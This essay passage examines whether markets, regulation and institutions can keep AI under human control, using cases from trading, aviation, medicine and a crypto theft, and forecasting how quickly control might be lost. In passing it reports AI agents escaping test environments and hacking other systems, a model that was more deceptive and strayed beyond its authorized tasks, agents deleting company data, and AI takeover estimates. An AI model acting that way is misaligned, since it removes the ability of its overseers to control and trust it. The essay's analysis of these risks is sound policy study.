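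People who discuss these outcomes don't always distinguish between them. One commenter gave a single probability of about 40 percent to something like gradual disempowerment or extreme power concentration with the loss of democracy. The distinction matters for what could be done, because a ruler can change course and has their own reasons to keep the machines obedient, though it may not seem to matter much to someone who would lose all influence either way.

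Power concentration could still be permanent. Past dictators died, while a ruler with automated forces might use new medicine to live indefinitely. Such a ruler could easily afford to be generous. One critic put the cost of feeding all of humanity at about 1 percent of the world's output. A defender replied that giving everyone today's standard of living would take roughly all of it, but even that would be 1 percent of an economy a hundred times as large. Some rulers might begrudge even this if they thought a rival state was spending its money on weapons instead. Other rulers could pay for everyone's comfort or stop paying, and the people who depended on the money could not make them continue.

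## Whether institutions can hold the drift in check

Nobody would have to count on a ruler's generosity if the drift stopped long before people became unnecessary. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, make the best-developed case that it will stop in time. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed economies over decades while people stayed in charge of them. They argue that people can also stay in control of AI, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They expect market forces to be the main reason AI stays under control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth a firm's money.

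### Why keeping control might pay

The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool that warned doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been detecting the treatment instead of the disease. Narayanan and Kapoor think risks like this explain why organizations adopt AI slowly where mistakes are serious, and they expect adoption there to stay slow.

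Better models haven't removed the problem. Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), the text of a conference talk, reported tests of models that three leading developers had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points. An agent with 70 percent accuracy might always succeed on the same 70 percent of tasks, which a firm could then safely automate. Or it might fail unpredictably on any task three times in ten, which would make it nearly useless without supervision.

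Programming is the best test so far, because agents are good at it and few regulations limit their use. Narayanan and Kapoor's *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026) divides the job into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering something the team can answer for. Among 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30 percent more releases. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people are still the bottleneck in deciding and delivering, and that better models alone won't change this.

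The same figures suggest that the pressure to skimp on the work people still do could grow as AI does more of the job, because firms would gain more from it. Suppose agents write code eight times as fast as people and the rest of the job doesn't change. If writing code used to take about a quarter of a team's time, releases rise by 30 percent, and deciding and delivering now take about 96 percent of the team's time. Halving the time spent on them would nearly double the team's output. Before agents, the same cut would have raised output by less than 60 percent.

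Narayanan and Kapoor accept that competition can make firms careless. Meatpackers, mine owners, steamboat operators and garment makers all let safety decline in the nineteenth or early twentieth century, because other people bore the harm and customers could rarely judge the danger. They argue that such races end when regulation makes firms bear the cost. A government can do this through inspections, liability or mandatory labels that let buyers tell safe products from unsafe ones.

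Narayanan and Kapoor's main modern example is self-driving cars. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and leads the industry in safety. Cruise moved faster, had worse safety outcomes and lost its licence, and its owner decided to shut it down. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and Uber had to sell the unit. Tesla has also been aggressive and faces lawsuits, though nobody yet knows how much this will cost it. Narayanan and Kapoor believe safety helped cause success here. Four companies are too few to establish that, and Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, could afford to wait.

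The example is also better evidence about accidents than about control. Waymo succeeded by building a car that needs no driver, so the market rewarded it for delegating carefully rather than for keeping a person at the wheel. People still have effective control over the arrangement as a whole, because a state can revoke a licence and most adults can still drive.

### Where the argument is weaker

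Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, so their optimism doesn't extend to the rivalries in which speed matters most. They also describe social media as a case that went badly. TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to act on the harm that many people blame on those algorithms. Investigators can usually establish whether a car caused a crash, but researchers still disagree about what recommendation algorithms do to people. A company whose algorithm makes its users miserable may therefore never face consequences.

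A gradual loss of human control would be harder to trace to one cause than a car crash, and in that way more like the harms of social media. It would result from many decisions, by insurers and ministries for example, and the people who lost influence might not know whom to blame.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, objects that slow adoption is evidence about institutions and very weak evidence about the technology. It also disputes that people working with AI will keep outperforming AI alone. After the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, Kasparov argued for years that a person and a computer together would beat the strongest computer. According to the reply, the person had become useless by around 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor regard chess as an exception that depends on fast calculation, but the reply points out that speed doesn't explain AI's success at predicting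 protein shapes or proving theorems. If human review stops improving business decisions, as it stopped improving chess moves, competing firms will stop paying for it.

Chess also offers some encouragement. People still play in tournaments because organizers ban computer assistance and spectators want to watch people. A rule can preserve a human role that adds nothing to the quality of play. But a tournament loses nothing by enforcing that rule, whereas a bank that kept loan officers who were slower and less accurate than AI would lose customers.

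Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even if the technical obstacles disappear, people can collectively choose to keep humans accountable through norms, law and policy. Some critics think paying people to stay in control will cost too much. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that stories of unsupervised agents deleting a company's data go viral because such carelessness is unusual. They admit that nobody has good data on how common such carelessness is, and they call this one of the most critical gaps in what we know.

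Their answer depends on governments being able to make and enforce rules. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan concede that veto points and procedures added over decades have weakened the American government's ability to do this. They still want it to get better at ordinary policymaking, because they think the alternative, emergency powers over what companies may release, would be more burdensome and less effective. That may be good advice, but it makes the check on delegation depend on an improvement that hasn't happened. That improvement would be even harder to achieve if the agencies meant to supervise delegation had themselves come to depend on AI.

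Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI begins to improve itself. They also decline to predict what would come after the world of advanced AI they describe. Their argument could therefore be right about the next two decades and still leave open whether people keep control after that.

### What a counter-pressure needs

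The penalty in the insurers' game worked if it exceeded what a firm gained by dropping review. Outside the game, the penalty a firm expects depends on how much harm it does, how much of that harm investigators can trace to it, and how much of the traced harm courts and customers make it bear. Suppose an insurer gains 10 by dropping review and does harm worth 100 to other people. If investigators can trace half of that harm and the insurer has to bear 40 percent of the traced amount, it expects to lose 20 and keeps its reviewers. If they can trace only a tenth, it expects to lose 4 and drops them.

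Delay has a similar effect. If the harm appears after ten years and the insurer values money next year at 90 percent of money this year, the expected loss of 20 is worth only about 7 today, so the insurer drops review. In general, a counter-pressure deters the firm only if q × s × δᵀ × H is greater than g, where q is the share of the harm that people can trace, s is the share of that traceable harm that the firm has to bear, δ is the discount factor, T is the delay in years, H is the harm and g is the gain.

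Four conditions follow from this. People must be able to trace the harm to whoever caused it. The harm should fall on the firm itself or on customers who can leave. Where it falls on anyone else, a regulator must be able to fine the organization responsible, which is difficult if it can move abroad or is a government agency. All of this must also happen in time. Firms give less weight to later penalties, and the staff who could have taken the decisions back from AI may be gone by then, in which case the firm would pay the fine and go on as before.

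### Trading at machine speed

Stock markets handed decisions to machines long before other industries did, so they show what regulators did once the machines failed. On May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, in what became known as the flash crash. In 13 minutes, one fund manager's algorithm sold about 35,000 E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the level of a share index. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m. Selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and prices began to recover, though the fund's algorithm kept selling for about six more minutes.

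Five seconds is too short for anyone to discuss what to do. People had decided in advance when the market should stop, and a machine carried out the decision. According to Cooley's *SEC Approves Two Pilot Programs to Address Market Volatility*, an older set of rules for halting the whole market had stopped trading only once since 1988 and did not do so in the flash crash.

Regulators responded quickly to the crash of May 6, 2010. According to its *Investor Bulletin*, the SEC, which oversees American securities markets, approved trial rules in June 2010 for pausing trade in individual shares. In May 2012 it approved a more refined mechanism, which blocks trades after a large and sudden change in a share's price. The full account of the crash, the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), took almost five months. Regulators could act before they fully understood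 the crash because the harm was plain and they already had authority over the exchanges.

The next large failure happened even though the SEC had required brokers since 2010 to have controls that stop faulty orders before they reach the market. In late July 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed new software incorrectly, and on August 1 this set off a defective function that the firm had left in its system for years. The SEC (2013) found that Knight's system sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and that Knight lost over $460 million. Before the market opened, another Knight system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but nobody acted on them.

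The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule. Knight's own loss was about 38 times as large, so competition and the firm's interest in surviving should have given it far more reason to be careful than a fine would. Knight still didn't check its software properly. A firm may underestimate a risk that would ruin it, especially if nothing has gone wrong yet.

These reforms made automated trading safer without returning any trading decisions to people. Regulators accepted that machines would buy and sell faster than anyone could follow, and limited what the machines could do. People gave up control of individual trades but kept effective control of the rules, which they have since rewritten. For most purposes that arrangement was reasonable. It was also easy to supervise, because prices show within seconds that something is wrong, whereas a ministry whose software drafted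 worse and worse laws would have no such signal.

### Cockpits and clinics

Regulators have refused to remove people from airline cockpits. American and European airliners fly with at least two pilots, and manufacturers and airlines have looked into letting one rest during the cruise while the other flies alone. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpits, nobody could adequately show this to be as safe as having both at the controls. A lone pilot could fall ill or doze off, and a colleague woken in an emergency needs time to become fully alert.

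Aviation meets all four conditions unusually well. Investigators can generally work out why an airliner crashed. The airline loses an aircraft and its reputation. Regulators can ground a fleet, and they approve changes before passengers fly. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that aviation regulators held AI to existing safety standards instead of lowering them to encourage its use.

But the standard is safety, and regulators have allowed machines to replace people when that standard was met. Airliners used to carry a flight engineer, who monitored the engines and other systems. In 1981 a US presidential task force accepted that two pilots could safely fly a new generation of jets without a flight engineer, and the job has largely disappeared. If someone builds a cockpit that is as safe with one pilot, or with none, the current rule gives regulators little reason to insist on two.

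Utah is testing how far doctors can withdraw from prescribing. Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) describes a trial that began on October 5, in which Nolla Health's AI system prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of creams and other skin treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the system's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

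These stages make statistical sense. If the system made a serious mistake with one patient in a hundred, there would be a 37 percent chance of no such mistake in the first 100 patients, but less than a 1 percent chance of none in the first 500. Acne is also a good place to start, since a patient can stop using a cream that irritates the skin.

The trial measures whether the system is reliable enough for doctors to stop checking it, but not whether doctors could take the work back ten years later, when acne may be one of hundreds of conditions that new doctors have never treated on their own. At present doctors have strong reasons to be careful. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide lists malpractice liability, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices, and it cites a survey in which only about 12 percent of American doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in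 2024. But liability protects human judgment only as long as that judgment is better than the machine's. Once the machine makes fewer mistakes, a patient may sue a doctor who overrules it and turns out to be wrong.

### What Binance changed after a theft

If losses make firms restore human review, the largest cryptocurrency theft on record should have had that effect. In late October 2026, hackers whom the FBI linked to North Korea stole about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance. According to Binance's account in The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), the hackers posed as company executives in a job interview and got an employee to download a coding assignment that infected a work computer. On October 20 they used that computer and one of Binance's AI tools to take over the devices of two engineers, one of whom had permission to install software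 on Binance's systems. Nine days later they used that permission to run a program that authorized the transfers.

Much of Binance's exposure to the hack came from its decision to let software approve payments quickly. In The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026), Goncalo Magalhaes of the security firm Immunefi explains that Binance keeps money in wallets connected to the internet, trading some security for the speed customers expect. Binance's own systems signed the withdrawals, so the hackers didn't need to steal the secret keys to those wallets.

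Binance replaced the affected devices, rebuilt its wallet system, tightened its access controls and expanded its use of AI to detect unusual behaviour. The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) adds that Binance rebuilt its internal AI tools, commissioned outside security reviews and will invest more in AI security. Neither outlet lists a new requirement for a person to approve large withdrawals, though Binance may have added one, since it is keeping some measures secret. The changes it advertised, presumably to reassure customers, are mostly better technology and stricter permissions.

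Customers put modest pressure on Binance. Khaleej Times' *Binance sees outflows stabilising as exchange returns online after $6.3 billion heist* (2026) reports that they withdrew a net $3.64 billion, or 2.1 percent of the exchange's assets. An outside estimate of $5.81 billion would be about 3.4 percent. Binance promised to cover the stolen money itself, which made customers less likely to leave and gave the exchange a strong reason to prevent another theft.

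Narayanan and Kapoor's argument predicts this outcome for accidents. The harm was traceable, the firm bore the cost, and it fixed the weaknesses that the hackers had used. The case is less encouraging for anyone who expects losses to bring people back into decisions. A person approving each payment would have slowed the service for everyone, and might have approved the stolen transfers too if they looked routine. The case can't settle whether losses will have that effect, because a theft by outsiders is different from a bad decision by an AI system. Still, a firm with billions of dollars at stake appears to have chosen to improve its automation rather than have people approve payments.

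### Requiring a human reviewer

Legislators often try to keep control of AI by requiring a person to approve its actions. Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of requiring approval for every action. They expect that either the reviewer will approve actions without scrutiny, or a less safe competitor without a reviewer will win. They prefer audits, monitoring that alerts a person to unusual events, automatic shutdowns, and limits on what a system can access.

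*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that reviewing AI makes people worse at reviewing it. An agent produces more plans, messages and results than anyone can read, and asks for approval so often that people stop paying attention. If reviewers see the AI's answer before forming their own, they are more likely to agree with it. Experienced programmers tend to assume that an agent will do what its plan says and that code is correct if it passes its tests. Because developers train models partly on people's reactions, careless approvals may teach later models to produce whatever reviewers let through.

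Boredom becomes more of a problem as the AI improves. Suppose a reviewer checks 200 decisions a day and the system gets one in a thousand wrong. The reviewer will see about one mistake a week, and would need unusual discipline to stay as careful at the end of the week as at the start.

Reviewers can also lose their skills, as pilots who rely on autopilot do. Mitchell and colleagues trace this concern to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who called it an irony of automation in 1983. The argument is well supported in aviation and process control, but much of the evidence on AI agents is recent and self-reported. Nobody yet knows how quickly a skilled reviewer declines, or how much a better design could help.

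They suggest that software could make a reviewer stop and think at important points, and show what the agent has done so far instead of only asking for a yes or no. They also suggest that employers could rotate reviewers before they tire, teach them to recognize fatigue, and give them regular work without AI. The Financial Times column in The Straits Times reports that airlines similarly train pilots in how automation fails and encourage them to fly by hand now and then. These measures take time, so an employer under competitive pressure will be inclined to drop them but keep the reviewer. A rule that requires only a reviewer's signature would allow this.

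The same column mentions Amazon has reportedly told junior and mid-level software engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for changes they make with AI. This rule works against the drift toward delegation, even though Amazon is in a competitive industry, and the senior engineers know the work. But they learned it by writing code themselves, which their successors may not do.

### Laws and proposals at the end of 2026

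The European Union's AI Act, the broadest law in force, requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. According to Mitchell and colleagues, such oversight includes being able to interpret a system's outputs, override them, and stay alert to the habit of trusting them too much. These requirements come close to defining effective control, but the law barely addresses whether a reviewer with a full queue can meet them.

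The Act also covers the companies that build general-purpose models. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission could now evaluate these models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore regulate foreign companies that want European customers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the Act exempts such tests as research.

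The United States has proposals but no comparable statute. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three bills, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. It would also let the government limit how quickly capabilities grow, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

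Liability for developers would help where markets fail, because it would make developers pay for harm to outsiders. However, all three proposals concentrate on the companies that build models and on the dangers of the models. A hospital could stop training doctors to diagnose, or a ministry could lose the ability to draft laws, while using a model that every regulator had approved. Kapoor and Narayanan object to restrictions on release for a different reason. They expect competitors and freely available models to catch up within months, so each restriction would gain little time and governments would have to keep adding more. They would rather focus on the places where people use AI, which is also where people gain or lose control of decisions.

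Developers sometimes hold back a model without a law requiring it. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. This supports the view that poorly controlled AI is bad for business, since customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions. But the delay was short, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Customers can also trust a model that passes such tests with more of their decisions, so good alignment testing may speed up delegation while making it safer.

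On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing they had adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) says they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push developers toward kinds of training it doesn't capture well.

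An effective limit would give institutions more time to react, which is the condition that rapid progress threatens most. But there would still be reasons to delegate to systems below the limit. The insurers, for example, could settle every claim automatically with a model much less capable than the best ones now on sale.

Britain wants governments to agree directly on keeping humans in control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. An international agreement could ease the fear of falling behind countries with looser rules, which no national law can do. But the compact is only a plan so far, and "human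 oversight" could mean anything from signing off each decision to being able to manage without the system. Business Quarter reports that Burnham wants international principles before a British AI law, so British firms may wait some time for either.

### Keeping the ability to take over

Most of these measures would make AI less likely to hurt someone, but a delegated system can be safe and still leave people without influence. A benefits office's software might make fewer mistakes than its staff did, pass every audit and answer appeals within a day. But if no person can any longer work out who should get what, voters who want a more generous system will have to rely on the software to design one and accept its estimate of what is affordable.

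Narayanan recognizes this danger. In his talk, he calls a future in which AI systems own and run companies and hire and fire people "already dystopian", whether or not the systems are aligned. He also warns that using agents as black boxes will lead people to give up control gradually. He relies on policy and politics to prevent this, and admits that it will be hard. The two sides of the debate agree about much of the danger but disagree about whether society will act in time.

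Moon and Boudreaux recommend measures aimed at control itself, including a minimum number of people who must belong to any decisive coalition in areas such as government, the armed forces and critical infrastructure. If the town committee had required three human votes for every proposal, its six AI members could never have adopted one without human support. That rule would not have helped against the AI that wrote the only budget, so a minimum number of human votes must be combined with a second source of proposals. Moon and Boudreaux also want organizations to test whether they could restore human decision-making, and to keep the expertise they would need to do so.

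Even within a single field, these measures differ from the ones that prevent accidents. Airlines already encourage pilots to fly by hand, but the other entries in the right-hand column below only illustrate what a rule could require.

| Field | Measure against accidents | Measure that preserves effective control |
|---|---|---|
| Share trading | The exchange pauses trading after a sudden price change | Brokers rehearse a day of trading without algorithms |
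| Airliners | Regulators require two pilots | Pilots regularly fly by hand |
| Prescribing | Doctors check a weekly sample | Some doctors diagnose without AI and train others to do it |
| State benefits | Auditors measure the error rate | Staff decide some claims themselves, and legislators can get an independent draft of new rules |

The direct cost of such rehearsals could be small. An office that worked without AI for one week a year, and got through only a tenth of its usual work that week, would lose less than 2 percent of its annual output. A modest penalty for skipping the rehearsal could outweigh that loss. Keeping enough trained people to do even that tenth would cost much more, and an office that had already let them go would have to hire and train replacements before its first rehearsal.

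Markets won't pay for the rehearsals, because a loss of collective control meets none of the four conditions. Nobody can trace the loss to one firm, and each firm bears only a tiny share of it. The agencies that might regulate it are delegating too, and the damage may become obvious only after the people with the necessary skills have retired. A government would have to require the rehearsals before anything had gone wrong, and keep paying for them through years when the machines made fewer mistakes than the people training to replace them.

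## How far the drift should change the probabilities

If governments never pay for those rehearsals, muddling through could still appear to be working, with full shops and regular elections, while people lost the ability to take decisions back from AI. Metaculus users give the middle outcomes a 64 percent probability, but how reassuring that is depends on how much of it covers worlds that end this way.

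The figure can be too reassuring for two reasons. Forecasters may count a world as muddling through after people have lost effective control of it, and even a correct forecast for 2050 doesn't cover 2080. But a critic who corrects for both problems can lower the figure too far by subtracting a danger that the forecasters had already allowed for.

The forecasts below are real, but the shares and yearly rates in the worked examples are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

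### Worlds that continue without people in charge

On Manifold, Futurama means that AI produces great advances "but our civilization recognizably continues". That description doesn't require people to be in charge. The same world could therefore count as Futurama on Manifold and as an existential catastrophe for Sienicki and Sienicki, who include permanent disempowerment even if people survive and prosper.

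Boaz Barak, who helped invent the five worlds, writes in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) that a future in which AI or a few unelected people control humanity is bad even if everyone is well off. But a forecaster choosing among the five worlds may think first about whether life is pleasant, and only later, if at all, about who is in control.

Let f be the share of middle-outcome worlds in which people have already lost effective control by 2050. The chance of a middle outcome under human control is then 64 × (1 − f) percent. This is 58 percent if f is a tenth, 48 percent if f is a quarter, and 32 percent if f is a half.

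One way to choose f is to consider each world separately. AI-Fizzle probably contributes nothing, since its AI is too weak for people to depend on it so heavily. If people have lost control in a tenth of Futurama worlds and a fifth of AI-Dystopia worlds, Metaculus users' probabilities for those worlds would fall by 2.7 and 4.9 percentage points, which makes f about 12 percent. For f to be much higher in 2050, skills would have to disappear faster than the people who have them retire. On this reasoning, the classification problem is probably modest in 2050 and grows afterwards.

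Some worlds are hard to classify as existential catastrophes or not. A commenter on *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* imagines a dictatorship in which AI keeps a single immortal person in power. That world is bad, but whether it is irreversibly bad depends on the ruler's psychology. It is a case of power concentration, since somebody still has effective control. A forecaster who thought the ruler had a 30 percent chance of eventually giving power back might count it as 70 percent of an existential catastrophe.

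Such questions may also be hard to settle. Manifold's market depends on the opinion of its moderators in 2150. If they have grown up in a world where nobody overrules AI systems, they might consider that normal and settle the market as Futurama.

Forecasters could avoid much of this by asking directly who can change and reverse important decisions. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the disempowerment paper with Kulveit, described one attempt in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization. Another co-author, who runs Metaculus, is working with others on a "Gradual Disempowerment Index". Duvenaud thinks it will be very hard to build because its designers have to define what it means for a group to want something, and then work out what would have happened if the group had wanted something else.

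### After 2050

Duvenaud also gives a reason to worry about the date. He thinks the early part of the process could be pleasant for most people, since nearly all goods and services would become much cheaper. People might then live for a long time in his "kind of OK" state, without power but in luxury apartments, while the machine economy kept doubling. The danger would come once that economy had grown so large that land or energy became scarce again and people had to compete with machines for it. A forecaster who looked at the world during the comfortable period would see civilization continuing.

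Mowshowitz likewise distinguishes two phases of advanced AI. People must survive the first, and in the second they must keep effective control even though AI outperforms them at almost everything by a growing margin. Surviving the first phase only gives them the chance to attempt the second.

How much the date matters depends on the hazard rate, which here is the chance per year that a world still under human control permanently loses that control. If the rate stays constant at h, the share of worlds still under control after t years is (1 − h)ᵗ. Over 50 years, a rate of 0.2 percent leaves about 90 percent of worlds under human control, a rate of 1 percent leaves 61 percent, and a rate of 3 percent leaves 22 percent. The table applies these rates to the 64 percent after removing different values of f.

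| Share f already out of control in 2050 | Under control in 2050 | In 2100, at 0.2% a year | In 2100, at 1% a year | In 2100, at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 58% | 39% | 14% |
| A tenth | 58% | 52% | 35% | 13% |
| A quarter | 48% | 43% | 29% | 10% |
| A half | 32% | 29% | 19% | 7% |

Within these ranges, the hazard rate has a larger effect than f. Raising f from zero to a quarter takes away 16 points, while raising the hazard rate from 0.2 to 3 percent can take away 44.

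The forecasts are weak evidence about the rate. Metaculus users give the middle outcomes about 64 percent in 2050, and Manifold traders give them 51 to 55 percent in 2150. If the same people had made both forecasts, the figures would imply that the probability of the middle outcomes falls by roughly 0.2 percent a year. But the two groups are different, and both totals may reflect the list of five options more than the forecasters' beliefs. The calculation also counts worlds that leave the middle for Singularia or extinction, and it misses worlds where humans lose control while civilization recognizably continues.

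If the rate is constant, people eventually lose control of every world. At 1 percent a year, they lose control of half of the worlds within 69 years, and at 0.2 percent, within about 346 years. This follows from assuming that the rate never falls to zero, so it shouldn't persuade anyone who doubts that assumption.

Suppose instead that the rate starts at 1 percent and shrinks by 5 percent each year, so that it is 0.95 percent in the second year. Over an unlimited future, the yearly rates add up to 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. The share of worlds in which humans never lose control is then about e^(−0.2), or 82 percent. If the rate started at 3 percent and shrank equally fast, that share would be 55 percent. If the rate started at 1 percent and grew by 5 percent a year, humans would still be in control after 50 years in only about 12 percent of worlds.

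There are reasons to expect either. Regulators learn from failures, as they did after the flash crash, and Paul Christiano thinks that nearly all the risk of an AI takeover falls within ten years of building powerful AI. But a slow drift may become more dangerous as the people who remember how to do the work retire and AI pulls further ahead of humans. The best evidence would be a record of whether organizations that tried to take decisions back from AI found it easier or harder over time.

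Uncertainty about the rate is a reason for some optimism. Someone unsure of the rate should average the outcomes instead of the rates, which gives a higher chance of keeping control. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.2 percent or 3 percent a year. A constant rate of 1.6 percent, the average of the two, would leave about 45 percent of worlds under control after 50 years, but averaging the two outcomes gives 56 percent. By then about four fifths of the worlds still under control would have the lower rate, so the average danger among them would have fallen even if no institution had improved.

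These rates should also cover only permanent losses of control. If people lost control at a rate of 1 percent a year but regained it at 4 percent a year, they would be in control about four fifths of the time in the long run.

### Securing control first

A world can also leave the uncertain state in a good way, for instance if governments make human control permanent through verifiable treaties and institutions that stay able to take over from AI. Suppose that each year people lose control in 1 percent of the undecided worlds and secure it in 2 percent. After 50 years, they have lost control in about 26 percent of all worlds and secured it in 52 percent, and 22 percent are still undecided. If those rates continue, people eventually lose control in a third of all worlds and secure it in the rest.

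If h is the rate of loss and s the rate of reaching security, the share of cases that eventually end in loss is h/(h + s), which depends only on the ratio of the two rates. A pause in AI development that slowed the drift and the building of institutions equally would delay the outcome without improving it. A pause would help if institutions kept improving while AI did not advance.

Duvenaud describes a race of this kind. People now have a lot of influence but coordinate poorly. He expects their influence to decline while AI makes coordination easier, so much depends on whether they still have enough influence when a lasting agreement becomes possible. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that rival powers could together design an AI to enforce such an agreement, and that each could inspect the AI beforehand.

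Both recognized that a system powerful enough to secure human control permanently could also make a bad arrangement permanent. Duvenaud also pointed out that every empire that tried to fix its values forever has failed. If he is right, secure human control may not last either. If people lost control in even 0.1 percent of the remaining secure worlds each year, they would have lost it in half of them after about 700 years.

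Muddling through starts at 64 percent, and removing the 12 percent of those worlds that are already out of control in 2050 leaves 56 percent. If people eventually lose control in a third of the remaining worlds, 38 percent are left, so the drift has moved 26 points from muddling through to existential catastrophe. If the hazard rate instead starts at 1 percent and shrinks by 5 percent a year, with no second exit, 46 percent are left and the drift has moved 18 points. Either revision would be large, and may be too large if the forecasters had already counted some of the drift.

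### What forecasters may already have counted

The 64 percent for the middle outcomes includes AI-Dystopia, so few people should have found all of it reassuring. AI-Fizzle and Futurama have a combined probability of 39 percent. If f is a quarter, worlds where people have lost control make up 16 of the 64 points. If the forecasters put all of those worlds in AI-Dystopia, the 39 percent needs no correction. If they spread them across the middle outcomes in proportion to each one's probability, it falls to 29 percent. The correction for 2050 therefore ranges from zero to ten points, depending on where the forecasters put these worlds, which Metaculus did not ask them.

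Published estimates of AI catastrophe overlap in similar ways. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. In three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts considered 24 risks, each rating the ones they knew about. They estimated the chance that each risk would lead to catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took new measures, and again if governments and companies took pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

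| Risk | No new measures | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The figures in the middle column add up to 77 percent, but that sum is not the chance of a catastrophe, because the risks can overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the four risks overlapped completely, the chance that at least one led to catastrophe would be 21.5 percent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability, and they warn that the catastrophes are probably correlated.

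An expert worried about competitive delegation might count the drift under several of the 24 risks, including competitive dynamics, power centralization and "loss of human agency", which is defined to include people delegating key decisions to AI. Saeri and colleagues cite the argument from Kulveit's paper that power is widely shared today because institutions need people. They use it to explain why centralization stays dangerous even with pragmatic measures.

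The study may also underestimate the drift. Its definition of catastrophe treats more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion and a worldwide "authoritarian lock-in" as equally severe. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to picture sudden harms this large than gradual ones. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the experts' concerns but only twentieth by severity, which could mean the severity scale missed part of what worried them.

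Even with pragmatic measures, the experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2030. Five percent over five years is about 1 percent a year, which shouldn't be used as the hazard rate for losing control because a $100 billion loss counts as a catastrophe and can be over in a year or two. The more useful result is that pragmatic measures cut the estimate for competitive dynamics by more than half and the estimate for power centralization by less than two fifths. The experts seem to think competition is easier to restrain than concentrated power, although they may have imagined different measures. People who specialize in AI risk may also worry more than other people.

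Christiano defined his 2023 estimates unusually clearly. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reports that he gave a 46 percent chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Of those 46 points, 22 are for AI takeover and 9 are for extinction by other means, such as a more destructive war or terrorism. The remaining 15 are for other mistakes during a period of rapid change, including "driving ourselves crazy", a permanent dystopia and unwise commitments.

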